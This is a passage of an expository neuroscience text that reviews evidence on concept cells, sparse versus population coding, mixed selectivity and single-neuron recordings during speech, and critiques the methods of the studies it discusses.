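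### How many cells, and how many items each?

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) turned that last point into an estimate in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. Their sessions averaged 42 units and 88 pictures, and they assumed that the two medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons.

If exactly one of those neurons stood for Jennifer Aniston, one for Halle Berry, and so on, the chance of recording any of the 88 relevant neurons would be about 42 × 88 / 1,000,000,000 per session, or one in 270,000, even if all 88 pictures showed different things. So each item must be represented by many neurons.

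Now suppose that many cells respond to each item, but each cell still responds to only one item. Waydo and colleagues estimate that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects. With 20,000 items, a given cell has a 0.44% chance of responding to one of the 88 pictures, so 42 units would include a responsive one in roughly one session out of five. The actual sessions had about eight responsive units each. A typical responsive cell therefore probably also responds to many items that the experimenters didn't show.

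The full estimate uses Bayes' rule. Let *a* be the share of all items to which a cell responds. If the cell responds to *s* of *S* pictures, the probability of that result is proportional to aˢ(1 − a)ˢ′, where s′ = S − s is the number of pictures without a response. Waydo and colleagues started by assuming that all values of *a* from 0 to 1 were equally likely, so the same expression gives the relative plausibility of each value after the experiment. This plausibility peaks at 1% for a cell that responds to one picture in 100 and at 0 for a cell that responds to none. They extended the method to whole sessions, so that unresponsive units also counted, and averaged the results for 1,425 units from 34 sessions. The mean was 0.54% with the strict threshold of five standard deviations and 1.2% with a threshold of three.

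| Share of items a cell responds to | Cells per item, out of a billion | Items per cell, out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (looser threshold) | 12 million | 240 |
| 0.54% (strict threshold) | 5.4 million | 108 |
| 0.23% (peak of the strict estimate) | 2.3 million | 46 |
| 0.005% (one item per cell) | 50,000 | 1 |

This code is very sparse compared with that in one part of the monkey's temporal lobe, where a typical neuron responds to about a third of the stimuli. But the estimate would have to be about a hundred times too high for each cell to respond to only one item.

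Waydo and colleagues thought their estimate was an upper bound. Up to 140 neurons lie within range of a four-wire electrode in one part of the hippocampus, yet researchers usually identify between one and five, and the undetected ones may respond to almost nothing. The pictures were also familiar to the patients, which probably raised the response rate. But some unresponsive units may have had no role in recognising objects, and leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised the estimate to 0.9%.

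The estimate also assumes that all cells are equally selective, which looks wrong. If every cell had a 0.54% chance of responding to any given picture, an average session should have had about 16 responsive units. It had half that many, though the number of pictures that evoked a response was close to the prediction. Some units probably responded to several pictures and many to none, in which case "about 100 items per cell" is an average over very different cells.

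Waydo and colleagues also describe one other defense of dedicated cells, which is that the cells might respond only to familiar or recently seen things. The list might then have a few hundred items instead of 20,000, and each cell might stand for only one or a few of them, though millions of cells would still fire to each item.

### What a cell's items have in common

De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, found that items that activated the same concept cell were more closely associated than other pairs. They studied 261 units, recorded from 49 patients, that had responded to more than one picture, and measured association by how often two items appear together in web searches. Twelve patients also rated the associations themselves. One unit fired to three of a patient's relatives and to two celebrities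 whom the patient associated with one of those relatives, but it did not fire to every relative in the set.

A unit that responded to one picture was more likely to respond to another if the two were strongly associated, but the effect was small. The chance was about 4% for a strongly associated picture and about 1% for a weakly associated one. Association explained the pairings better than three measures of visual similarity did.

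Quian Quiroga's group explains the pattern by partial overlap. Most of the cells that fire to Luke Skywalker fire only to him, but a few also fire to Yoda, and this overlap links the two in memory. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) gives the example of a cell that fired to photographs of the actor Mr. T, to his written name, and to Dolph Lundgren. Both actors played opponents of Sylvester Stallone's character in the *Rocky* films, but the cell did not fire to Stallone. A cell for the category "characters in *Rocky*" should have fired to him too, so Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute the pairing to the patient's own experience.

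Such links can form quickly. In a study that Arruda and Quian Quiroga review, patients learned to pair unrelated items, and some cells began to respond to the new partner of their original item. In about half of the cases, the new response was not detectably later than the original one, which suggests that the cell's tuning had changed and the new picture wasn't just reminding the patient of the old one. The overlap between patterns here seems to come from items having been experienced together, rather than from shared properties as in Földiák's tiger example. This kind of overlap is useful for remembering events but less useful for working out what a new tiger will do.

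### Concepts or looks?

Cao, Wang, De Falco and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, argue that many of these cells group people by appearance instead. Twelve patients viewed 500 photographs, ten each of 50 celebrities. Of the 1,577 units active enough to analyse, 155 distinguished between celebrities, and 102 of these responded to more than one person.

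The team passed the photographs through an artificial network trained to recognise faces, and used the network's activity to place the faces on a two-dimensional map, with similar-looking ones close together. For 42 of the 102 units, all the celebrities the unit responded to lay in a single region of the map. Cao and colleagues call these units feature neurons, and see them as a step between the visual analysis of a face and the concept of a person.

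The effects of looks and associations are hard to separate, because patients who rated two celebrities as closely associated also tended to rate them as looking alike, with an average correlation of 0.40. Ripeness and color would be similarly hard to separate in a laboratory where all the ripe apples were red.

Strangers' faces are a useful test because the patient knows nothing about them. For 26 units, the region found with celebrities also contained strangers, who evoked slightly more firing than strangers outside it (the effect was less than a fifth of a standard deviation). In a separate experiment, 61 of 658 units had such regions for computer-generated faces. The feature neurons fired at 264 milliseconds, earlier than units that grouped people by association (387 milliseconds) and units that responded to one person (438 milliseconds).

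Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject this interpretation. They object that each photograph appeared only once, that the criterion for a response was weak, and that the regions on the map have arbitrary shapes, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside. The weak criterion is a serious problem because 5% of units would pass Cao and colleagues' first test by chance. That is about 79 of the 1,577 units, or about half the 155 they found.

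Arruda and Quian Quiroga also argue that 438 milliseconds is too late for visual perception, but that figure is for units that responded to one person. Feature neurons fired much sooner, at 264 milliseconds. That doesn't show that their response is purely visual, though, because De Falco and colleagues found an average of 253 milliseconds for responses to associated pictures. Arruda and Quian Quiroga's last objection is that associations between the faces could still explain the tuning. This is plausible for celebrities, but it is hard to see how it would work for computer-generated faces, unless they reminded patients of people they knew.

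Some cells probably group people by looks and others by association. Of the 62 units that Cao and colleagues could sort, 16 grouped people by looks alone, 6 by association alone, 21 by both and 19 by neither. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, based on 3,173 neurons, extends the map idea from faces to objects in general. If this holds up, it will be hard to reconcile with the idea that these cells carry symbols, because looks vary by degrees and a cell tuned to a region of a map would have no sharp boundary between its items and everything else.

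### The same person in a different story

A symbol should stay the same when its surroundings change. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025), Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues tested this with nine patients. In each session they picked two people or places that had made some unit fire, and put each into two short stories. In one, the narrator visits the Iguazu Waterfalls at Christmas and meets the actor Jackie Chan, who admires the narrator's colourful shirt. Patients learned the four stories and then retold each one from a picture of its first element, such as Christmas.

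Of 737 units, 33 distinguished between the two people or places during learning, and 32 of these (97%) did not respond differently in the two stories. The team could follow 22 of the 33 while patients retold the stories. Sixteen still distinguished the people or places, and none distinguished the stories. A decoder given all the units in a session identified the person or place 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time. Guessing would give 50% for each.

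This is good evidence that the responses are stable, but with only 33 units, one exception is compatible with a true exception rate of up to about 16%. The person also had much the same role each time, as someone the narrator met, so the experiment did not test whether the activity stays the same when the person has a different role in the thought.

In rats and monkeys, hippocampal cells often do change their firing with the context. The human brain also has to keep track of context, and it may use other cells to do it. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) report in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* that distinct groups of neurons work together when people remember an item in its context. According to the University of Bonn (2026), where the work was done, an important next step is to test whether disrupting the interaction between the groups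 stops people from retrieving the right memory.

Urgolites, Wixted and colleagues (2022), in *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus*, disagree that the brain uses concept cells to remember events. They showed 34 patients a series of words, each shown twice, and the patients judged whether each word was new or repeated. A concept cell should fire both times. But about 0.25% of the responses in the hippocampus were unusually strong reactions to particular words on their second appearance. The three other regions tested showed no such pattern. They conclude that concept cells carry general knowledge, and that these rare responses carry the memory of having seen the word a few minutes earlier.

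The evidence for this second signal is weaker. Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025), in *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, looked for it in another group's recordings of 736 hippocampal neurons. The difference between hippocampus and amygdala was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the effect in the hippocampus alone was not (p = 0.07). The hippocampal effect was clear, however, for items that had raised a neuron's firing when the patient first studied them (p = 0.004). If such cells exist, Rey and colleagues had little chance of finding them with four stories per session.

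Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, followed 1,415 units in 17 patients through an evening of learning and the following night. They built a story from up to 12 pictures that had made units fire that morning. Of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to its written name, and the researchers counted only these as concept cells. The cells were already tuned this way before the patients saw the story. In the hippocampus and amygdala, these cells fired more in the five seconds before the matching picture appeared, while the patient was recalling it.

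During deep sleep the concept cells became active together again, especially during ripples, which are short bursts of fast rhythm in the hippocampus. They did not fire in the order of the story. In rats, cells that fire in sequence before the animal explores a new track can later mark successive places along it. Niediek and colleagues think that human cells differ because each already represents a particular concept when learning starts. So the cells seem to preserve which items were in the story, and some other activity must preserve their order.

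### Face cells that switch codes

All of these studies count spikes over several hundred milliseconds and assume that a cell's tuning stays the same throughout. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that tuning may change during that time in monkeys. They recorded from two face patches, small areas of cortex dense with face cells, while three macaques viewed more than a thousand faces and 1,392 other objects for 150 milliseconds each.

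They used an artificial network trained on object recognition to describe each image by 60 numbers, and modelled a cell's response as

r = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₆₀f₆₀,

where the f's describe the image and the c's are the cell's weights. If a cell measures the same thing in every image, the weights fitted to its responses to objects should also predict its responses to faces. Among 151 cells in one patch, they did not.

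Shi and colleagues then fitted the weights separately in windows of 20 milliseconds. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, the weights for faces and for objects roughly agreed, and the cells fired more the more face-like the image was. At about 100 milliseconds, the weights for faces changed across the population in less than 20 milliseconds. In 62% of the cells in one patch and 57% in the other, the weights on the main dimensions reversed, so the faces that had driven a cell hardest tended to drive it least. The cells also became sensitive to finer features, and one cell's new tuning ran from close-set eyes and a sharp chin to wide-set eyes and a round chin. The weights for objects did not change.

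This makes sense if the cells first help to detect a face and then help to identify it, since the features all faces share are useful for detection but not for telling two faces apart. With enough cells, decoders identified faces better from the later activity. A decoder trained on the early activity failed completely on the late activity, and vice versa.

Strong firing alone doesn't cause the switch. Pictures of animal bodies without faces made the cells fire more strongly than some faces did but didn't trigger it, while some degraded faces triggered it despite weak responses. A simple network model in which neighbouring cells inhibit each other can reproduce the switch.

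Doris Tsao, whose laboratory the team worked in, said in Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?* that "the idea that cells have these static tuning functions is simply not true". This seems right for face cells. A reductionist could reply that each cell has two fixed meanings and the state of the population determines which applies. But then nobody can interpret a cell's response without checking the other cells, so it fails Thorpe's test for a local code. The result may not extend to concept cells, which lie further along the pathway and start to respond at around 300 milliseconds, although Shi and colleagues did find similar but weaker switches in some cells outside the face patches.

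### What the method leaves out

A typical human session samples 40 or 50 units out of perhaps a billion and tests them with about 100 pictures, so a response to only one picture is much weaker evidence of selectivity than it sounds. Niediek and colleagues found 339 responsive units and removed the 25 that responded to more than one picture, so the remaining 314 were selected for responding to exactly one. The evening and morning tests used at most a dozen pictures. A cell that responds to 108 of 20,000 items, including one of 12 pictures, has only about a 6% chance of responding to any of the other 11. The 25 removed units were 7% of the responsive ones, which is about what one would expect if each cell responded to a hundred items.

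Selection also affects which cells get studied. Researchers pick the pictures that made a unit fire in the morning, then describe the units that respond to them later in the day. In the 2005 study, 87% of the units responded to nothing the team showed. Some of these may be concept cells whose concepts never came up, as Niediek and colleagues point out about their own unresponsive units. Others may do something unrelated to people or objects, and the recordings can't show which units are which.

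Multi-units, by contrast, make cells look less selective than they are. About two thirds of the units in the 2005 study were multi-units, as were six of the eight invariant units that responded to two different items. Some of those six may have been two neurons that each responded to one item.

Finally, an experimenter with one electrode can show a picture six times and average the responses, but the patient recognises Jennifer Aniston the first time. The brain has to do this from the activity of many neurons at a single moment, and recording them one by one can't show how their activity varies together.

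## Recording many neurons at once

Newer tools record many neurons at once. Some are probes with hundreds of recording sites along a thin shank, and others are microscopes that film neurons containing a molecule that glows when they fire. Simultaneous recording matters because neurons share noise. Suppose 100 neurons each give an estimate of the same quantity, with a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the average of the 100 has a variance of 0.01. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is (1 + 99 × 0.1)/100, or about 0.11, which is no better than nine independent neurons would give. Adding more neurons can never bring it below 0.1. But a readout that subtracts one neuron from another cancels the noise they share, so how much a group of neurons can convey depends on both how their activity varies together and the readout.

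### The population vector

In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys as they moved an arm from a central point towards targets around it. Most cells had broad tuning. Each fired most for one preferred direction and gradually less for directions further away, roughly following a cosine:

rate = b + m cos(θ − θ₀),

where θ is the direction of the movement, θ₀ is the cell's preferred direction, b is its average rate and m is the strength of its tuning. Georgopoulos treated the cells as voters. Each votes for its preferred direction with an arrow as long as its firing rate, and the sum of the arrows is the **population vector**.

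In an example with four neurons, b and m are both 20 spikes a second, and the movement is about 37 degrees above rightward, an angle whose cosine is 0.8 and whose sine is 0.6.

| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 36 | 36 to the right |
| Up | 32 | 32 upwards |
| Left | 4 | 4 to the left |
| Down | 8 | 8 downwards |

The votes add up to 32 to the right and 24 upwards, an arrow 37 degrees above rightward. None of the four neurons prefers that direction or could identify it alone. The method needs the neurons' preferred directions to be evenly spread. If a second "right" neuron is added, the same movement gives 68 to the right and 24 upwards, and the arrow drops to 19 degrees.

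In 1989 Georgopoulos's group trained a monkey to move a handle at right angles to the direction of a light. Before the arm moved, the population vector pointed roughly towards the light and then rotated to the direction of the coming movement. The rotation on its own doesn't prove that the brain passed through the directions in between, though it looks like the monkey working something out. A fading signal for "right" and a growing signal for "up" would also add up to a vector that turns smoothly.

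A weaker form of the mapping claim holds in this example. Each neuron has a label, its preferred direction, but the direction of the movement is given by the sum across neurons. The example also contains no symbols, because direction varies continuously.

### Activity as a point in space

Without their labels, the four rates form a list, (36, 32, 4, 8). In *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, Ostojic and Fusi (2023) describe the usual way of analysing such lists, which treats each one as a point in an activity space with one axis per neuron. As the activity changes, the point moves along a **trajectory**.

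The points usually don't fill the space. In the example, the rates of the "right" and "left" neurons always add up to 40, and so do those of "up" and "down". All possible movement directions therefore lie on a flat plane within the four-dimensional space, where they form a circle. Researchers call a smooth shape like this a **manifold**. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because a single angle gives the position on the circle, but its embedding dimension is two, because a circle doesn't fit on a straight line. A column on dimensionality in The Transmitter argues that reports of "low-dimensional" and "high-dimensional" brain activity often don't conflict, because they use different definitions. (Curved structures of this kind also turn up inside artificial networks.)

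A **subspace** is a flat slice of activity space, such as a line or a plane. A readout that takes a weighted sum of neurons' firing rates responds only to changes along one direction. If it adds the rates of two neurons, it gives 40 for both (10, 30) and (30, 10), so activity can move between those two points without changing the sum. Ostojic and Fusi call such directions output-null, or "private" to the neurons concerned. This could explain how a monkey's motor cortex can be active during the planning of a reach while the arm stays still, because the planning activity may lie in directions that cancel out on the way to the muscles.

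Subspaces also let one group of cells do several jobs. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes a study in which the activity patterns for gathering evidence and for committing to a decision were almost at right angles to each other. It argues that these patterns can come from one continuous pool of neurons, with no division into "evidence cells" and "commitment cells". It also warns that reducing recordings to two or three dimensions can distort them and make separate groups look continuous, so researchers need to repeat the analysis with different numbers of dimensions.

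### Mixed selectivity

Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, distinguish two ways a neuron with mixed selectivity can combine its variables. The mixing is linear if the neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of the effects of each variable, and nonlinear otherwise.

For example, a light and a tone can each be on or off, which gives four conditions. One neuron fires 20 spikes a second when the light is on, another when the tone is on, and a third only when both are on.

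| Condition | Light neuron | Tone neuron | Conjunction neuron | Light + tone − 2 × conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light only | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Tone only | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Suppose an animal must respond when a light or a tone is on, but not both. With only the light and tone neurons, the four conditions are the corners of a square, and the two that call for a response are diagonally opposite. No linear readout, which adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold, can separate those two corners from the others. This is the same task as firing only for 01 and 10 when two neurons code four items densely.

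Adding a neuron that mixes linearly, firing 10 for the light and 10 more for the tone, only tilts the square. The conjunction neuron lifts one corner off the plane and turns the square into a tetrahedron. The readout in the last column of the table then solves the task with any threshold between 0 and 20. There are 16 ways to divide four conditions into "yes" and "no". A linear readout can make 14 of these divisions on the square and all 16 on the tetrahedron.

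The conjunction neuron is easy to produce with a cell that adds the light and tone neurons' rates and fires only by the amount the total exceeds 20. Some readouts can also handle the square, since real neurons can do more than add and apply a threshold. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported that the dendrites of some human cortical neurons can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together.

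In this small example, a reductionist could correctly describe the conjunction neuron as a labelled cell that stands for "light and tone". But the number of conjunctions becomes a problem as variables are added. A population needs at least M − 1 neurons for a linear readout to make every possible division of M conditions. Twenty yes/no variables give about a million conditions and so require about a million neurons, and each further variable doubles the number. Tye and colleagues conclude that no simple circuit could mix everything at once, and propose that brain rhythms and chemical signals select which variables to mix at a given time.

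Nonlinear mixing also makes generalisation harder, as Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) explain in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*. If each of the four conditions had its own neuron, a readout that learned to detect the light with the tone off would fail once the tone came on, as with the tigers that each had their own neuron. With the dedicated light neuron, it would still work. Brains seem to compromise between mixing and generalisation. Walters (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and pre-frontal cortex*, highlights work by Silvia Bernardi and colleagues, who found that these areas represent task variables in a format that carries over to new situations.

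Whether a neuron counts as mixed also depends on which variables the experimenter uses. Kaufman and colleagues describe a cell that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. It is mixed in terms of those two variables but might be pure in terms of the action's value. If it tracks the expected amount, for instance, it fires equally for a guaranteed 5 drops and a 50% chance of 10. Variables that are correlated in behaviour can also make a neuron look mixed when it isn't. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding what neurons in calcium recordings respond to, attributed about 40% of apparent cases in the hippocampus to such correlations.

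### Does the brain use it?

The best-known evidence comes from *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, which Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues published in 2013. They reanalysed recordings of 237 neurons from two monkeys' prefrontal cortex, an area important for flexible behaviour. On each trial a monkey saw two objects one after the other. Depending on the task, it then either judged whether a second sequence was the same or picked out the two objects in the order they had appeared. Twelve possible sequences and two tasks gave 24 conditions.

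Many of the neurons mixed these variables nonlinearly. When the team artificially removed each neuron's average preference for one aspect of the task, a decoder could still recover that aspect from the whole population. They estimated the dimensionality of the activity by counting how many of the possible yes/no divisions of the conditions a linear readout could make. The estimate reached its maximum only after the team enlarged the population of 237 neurons by resampling the data, as Shi and colleagues note in their review of superposition. A simulated population of pure neurons with the same noise stayed below the maximum.

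On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality of the activity fell. A decoder could still tell which objects the monkey had seen, but the nonlinear part of the responses had shrunk. The result connects dimensionality to behavior, though only as a correlation. A lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the drop in dimensionality.

Mixing does not help with every task. Shi and colleagues distinguish classifying combinations of stimuli from recovering the individual stimuli. In simulations they review, mixing impaired recovery more than halving the neurons' gain or doubling the variability of their spike counts did.

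### Specialists and generalists in the mouse

One would expect to find flexible cells in prefrontal cortex, so a fairer test covers many areas. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, and a later version covers more than 14,000. The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members all train mice on the same task. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre and earn water. In some blocks of trials the pattern appears on the left 80% of the time, and in others it appears on the right equally often, so the mouse can learn which side to expect.

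For each neuron, Posani and colleagues estimated how strongly its firing depended on eight variables, including the side and contrast of the pattern, the current block, the mouse's choice, the reward and the movement of its whiskers. These eight estimates gave each neuron a position in an eight-dimensional space. If a region contains distinct functional types of neuron, they should form separate clusters in that space.

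An algorithm sorted the points into clusters, and a silhouette score measured how well separated the clusters were. For a neuron at an average distance of 2 from the others in its own cluster and 5 from those in the nearest other cluster, the score is (5 − 2)/5, or 0.6. A single long, thin cloud can get a fairly high score when an algorithm divides it into clusters, so the team compared each region's data with artificial data drawn from one smooth cloud of the same size and overall shape.

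Neurons clustered more than in the artificial data in only three regions: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the part of the touch cortex devoted to the forelimb. Even there, the clusters reflected combinations of variables. Clustering weakened from sensory regions towards those involved in cognition (a rank correlation of −0.63). When the team pooled all the neurons from regions that had failed the test, clear clusters appeared, because regions differ from each other even though neurons within a region mostly don't fall into types. Posani compares this to a map of voters, with clear clusters from a distance and mixed opinions close up, in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, which announced the *Nature* version of the paper in 2026.

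If the neurons in a region fell into k perfect types, the region would behave like k very large neurons, and its activity could have at most k dimensions. Consistent with this, regions with weaker clustering had higher dimensionality, measured by how evenly the activity spread over different directions.

However, a linear readout could make more than 90% of the yes/no divisions in every region, including the sensory ones. The light-and-tone example shows how both can be true. If the conjunction neuron fired only 2 spikes a second instead of 20, the tetrahedron would be almost flat, but a readout could still solve the task by multiplying that neuron's rate by 20, which would also multiply its noise by 20.

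The study is strong evidence against the idea that most cortical neurons specialize in parts of the task, but weaker evidence against specialists in general. The clustering test needed at least 50 sufficiently responsive neurons in a region, and a strict test on a small sample can miss real clusters. The trend from sensory to cognitive regions is more convincing than the clustering result because it doesn't depend on passing a threshold. The model predicted on average only 16% of the variation in a neuron's firing. A mouse version of the Jennifer Aniston unit that fired only to something absent from the task would have been excluded from the analysis as unresponsive.

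### The population doctrine and its opponents

Findings like these support the population doctrine, which Becket Ebitz and Benjamin Hayden described in a 2021 paper of that name. On this view, the brain's basic unit of computation is the population of neurons, whereas for Barlow it was the single cell. Ebitz and Hayden build the doctrine from five ideas: state spaces (another name for activity spaces), manifolds, coding dimensions, subspaces and dynamics.

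Some supporters call the older view Sherringtonian, after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing which neurons connect to which. They call their own view Hopfieldian, after John Hopfield, whose 1982 model of memory is a network that settles into one of several stable patterns of activity. In the Hopfieldian view, thinking consists of moving through a space of possible activity patterns or transforming one such space into another, and which neurons are involved is secondary.

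The doctrine contradicts the mapping claim but is compatible with the units claim. Hopfield's stable patterns are discrete, and a network can return to the same one repeatedly, so they could serve as elementary units even though every neuron takes part in many of them.

The opposing case is that neurons differ in their genes, shapes and connections, and it would be odd if none of this affected what they carry. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a heated workshop in 2023 at which defenders of specialisation cited direction-selective cells in visual cortex and cells in the rat's prefrontal cortex that respond to confidence and reward. Liam Paninski, a co-author of the mouse study, replied that single electrodes tend to miss these cells' quieter neighbours, which respond to a range of things. Anne Churchland, whose laboratory helped collect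 the mouse data, added that a brain with less structure is easier to build, because axons don't need such precise targets.

Even where neurons fall into distinct types, each type may not be dedicated to a particular variable. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study of rats choosing between rewards, in which neurons of the orbitofrontal cortex (part of the prefrontal cortex) formed clear clusters. The researchers could decode every variable they examined, such as the choice and the previous reward, from each cluster. Kaufman and colleagues also report that a rat's position can be decoded from the hippocampus after discarding all the place cells, the neurons that fire when the rat is in a particular spot, so other neurons there also carry information about place.

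Specialisation can also exist without specialised neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines artificial networks trained on several cognitive tasks. Their units don't form specialised groups, but some subspaces of their activity are specialised. Disrupting one subspace impairs one computation and spares another, and disrupting a different subspace does the reverse. If brains work this way, injuring a few neurons would slightly impair many functions, and a search for the neurons responsible for any one function would fail even though that function has its own subspace.

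### Different descriptions of one code

Researchers from both sides of this dispute have since argued that much of it is unnecessary. Khosla and colleagues, including Fusi and Nancy Kanwisher, who is known for finding a region of the human brain specialised for faces, presented their proposal in August 2026. They trace the apparent contradictions to four problems with terms such as "category selectivity" and "mixed selectivity". The terms lack consistent definitions, some describe single neurons while others describe the geometry of a population, many depend on the choice of axes, and many come with no test that could prove them wrong. The group proposes a precise definition and a measurable signature for each term.

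In the light-and-tone table, the columns show that each neuron has a clear job, and the rows place the four conditions at the corners of a tetrahedron. Rotating the axes, as with the apple neurons, would remove the clear jobs but leave the tetrahedron unchanged. The neurons in a recording can therefore be specialised while the code is high-dimensional, because specialisation concerns what each neuron responds to and dimensionality concerns how the conditions are arranged.

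This resolves some disputes but not the one about the mapping claim. Whether a region's cells fall into types is a question about single neurons, and in the mouse data for one task, they mostly do not. The axes are also not equivalent for the brain, because neurons have thresholds and every spike uses energy.

### What decoding leaves open

A decoder can find information that the brain never uses. In the earlier example, a readout that adds two neurons' rates gives the same result for (10, 30) and (30, 10). An experimenter who subtracts one rate from the other can tell them apart every time, and might report that the area "represents" whatever distinguishes them. In the terms of Pohl and colleagues, decoding can establish sensitivity but not functionality. The mouse results make this problem worse, because if a linear readout can extract over 90% of arbitrary divisions from every region of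 the cortex, decoding something from a region is poor evidence that the region has anything to do with it.

The other difficulty is defining a population. In The Transmitter's *The challenge of defining a neural population*, Mark Humphries writes that the term usually means whichever neurons the equipment happened to record, which can be a few hundred with electrodes or up to a million with calcium imaging. Humphries compares this to defining a city's population as everyone visible from a helicopter. Defining populations by anatomical borders is little better, because neighbouring regions of cortex connect directly in both directions.

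Humphries would prefer to draw borders by influence, so that two groups of neurons count as separate populations if each only weakly affects the other. Researchers don't yet have an established method for this, and the borders would move. In deep sleep, the activity of neurons across many millimetres of cortex starts to rise and fall together, and groups that were independent during the day become one population.

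## Recording human neurons during speech

The mouse task gave researchers eight variables to look for, and a session with pictures gives them about a hundred items. An hour of speech conveys thousands of meanings, including some, like "although" and "mercy", that can't be shown in a picture. If each unit of content had its own neurons, different ones would switch on and off several times a second as a person followed a story, and researchers recording in the right place should find some of them.

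### From words to numbers

Researchers transcribe what the patient heard, mark when each word began, and count each neuron's spikes in a window after that point, for example from 100 to 500 milliseconds.

They then replace each word with a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers that a program has learned from a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "clouds" is closer to "rain" than to "dad". Older programs such as Word2Vec give a word the same vector everywhere. Language models such as BERT and GPT-2 produce contextual vectors, which also depend on the neighbouring words, so "rose" has different vectors in "he picked the rose" and "he finally rose".

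An **encoding model** predicts a neuron's firing as a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a word, much as the face-cell study did with 60 numbers per image. Researchers fit the weights on some of the words and test the predictions on the rest. Like the preferred direction of a cell in motor cortex, the weights give the direction in which the neuron's firing rises fastest, but in a space of meanings instead of movements.

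Researchers can also look for meaning in the whole population. For every pair of words, they measure the distance between the two vectors and the distance between the two patterns of firing. If the two sets of distances correlate, words with similar meanings tend to evoke similar activity, whichever neurons are responsible. Even 400 words make 79,800 pairs, so a very small correlation can be highly statistically significant. Neighbouring words also tend to be similar in topic, and a neuron's firing tends to be similar from one moment to the next. Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, warn that this alone can produce false positives.

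### Cells for kinds of word

Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 people who were awake during brain surgery. Each patient listened to about 130 sentences containing some 460 different words. An algorithm sorted the words, represented as vectors, into nine domains, such as food, animals, actions and names. The team then tested whether each neuron fired differently to one domain than to all the others.

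Forty-eight neurons (17%) were selective for at least one domain. Of the 19 selective neurons in the first ten patients, 16 passed the test for exactly one domain. This is the nearest thing in language research to Konorski's gnostic units, but the preference was mild. The selectivity index averaged 0.32 in those 19 neurons, where 1 means that a cell responds to only one domain. If the index is the usual one, the difference between two firing rates divided by their sum, a typical selective cell fired about twice as much for its own domain as for the rest. A cell also counts as having a single domain if its second preference falls just short of significance.

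A decoder using all 48 selective neurons correctly identified the domain of a new word 36% of the time, against 11% for guessing. A decoder trained on the sentences also worked on short stories, with 28% accuracy. A domain such as food is still much less specific than a word such as "cake".

The neurons followed meaning more than sound, since "sun" and "son" evoked more different activity than "son" and "dad" did. Their responses also depended on the sentence. When the team played the same words in random order, the index fell from 0.34 to 0.19 in the nine selective cells they could compare. The decoder's accuracy was 26% on the tenth of words that were most predictable from the sentence so far, and 10%, no better than guessing, on the least predictable tenth. This is a problem for the idea that these cells carry word meanings, because an unexpected word still has a meaning, and the listener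 has to get it from the word itself. Some of the signal may reflect what the listener expects to hear.

Words with similar meanings evoked only slightly more similar activity. The correlation between distances in meaning and distances in firing was 0.04 by one method and 0.17 by another, so distances in meaning accounted for 0.2% and 3% of the variation in firing distances.

### Meaning spread over the hippocampus

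Concept cells are best known from the hippocampus and neighbouring regions, so recordings there test the mapping claim more directly. Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons while people listened to stories. Individual neurons responded most strongly to words from several unrelated categories, and the neurons' joint activity reflected a word's meaning.

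Distances between firing patterns followed distances in meaning when the team used contextual vectors, but the relation reversed with Word2Vec's static vectors. A neuron that stood for a dictionary word ought to match the static vectors at least as well, so the reversal counts against word-sized symbols in the hippocampus. Even with contextual vectors, the relation reversed among words of very similar meaning, whose patterns were further apart than expected. Franch and colleagues suggest that the brain exaggerates small differences so that noise doesn't blur near-synonyms together. Some of the match may also have little to do with meaning, because contextual vectors carry information about topic and position in the sentence too. Puffay, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus*, found that some of these cells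 respond mainly to the sound of speech. A cell that tracked loudness would appear to be selective for an odd assortment of words, because it would respond to whichever ones the narrator stressed.

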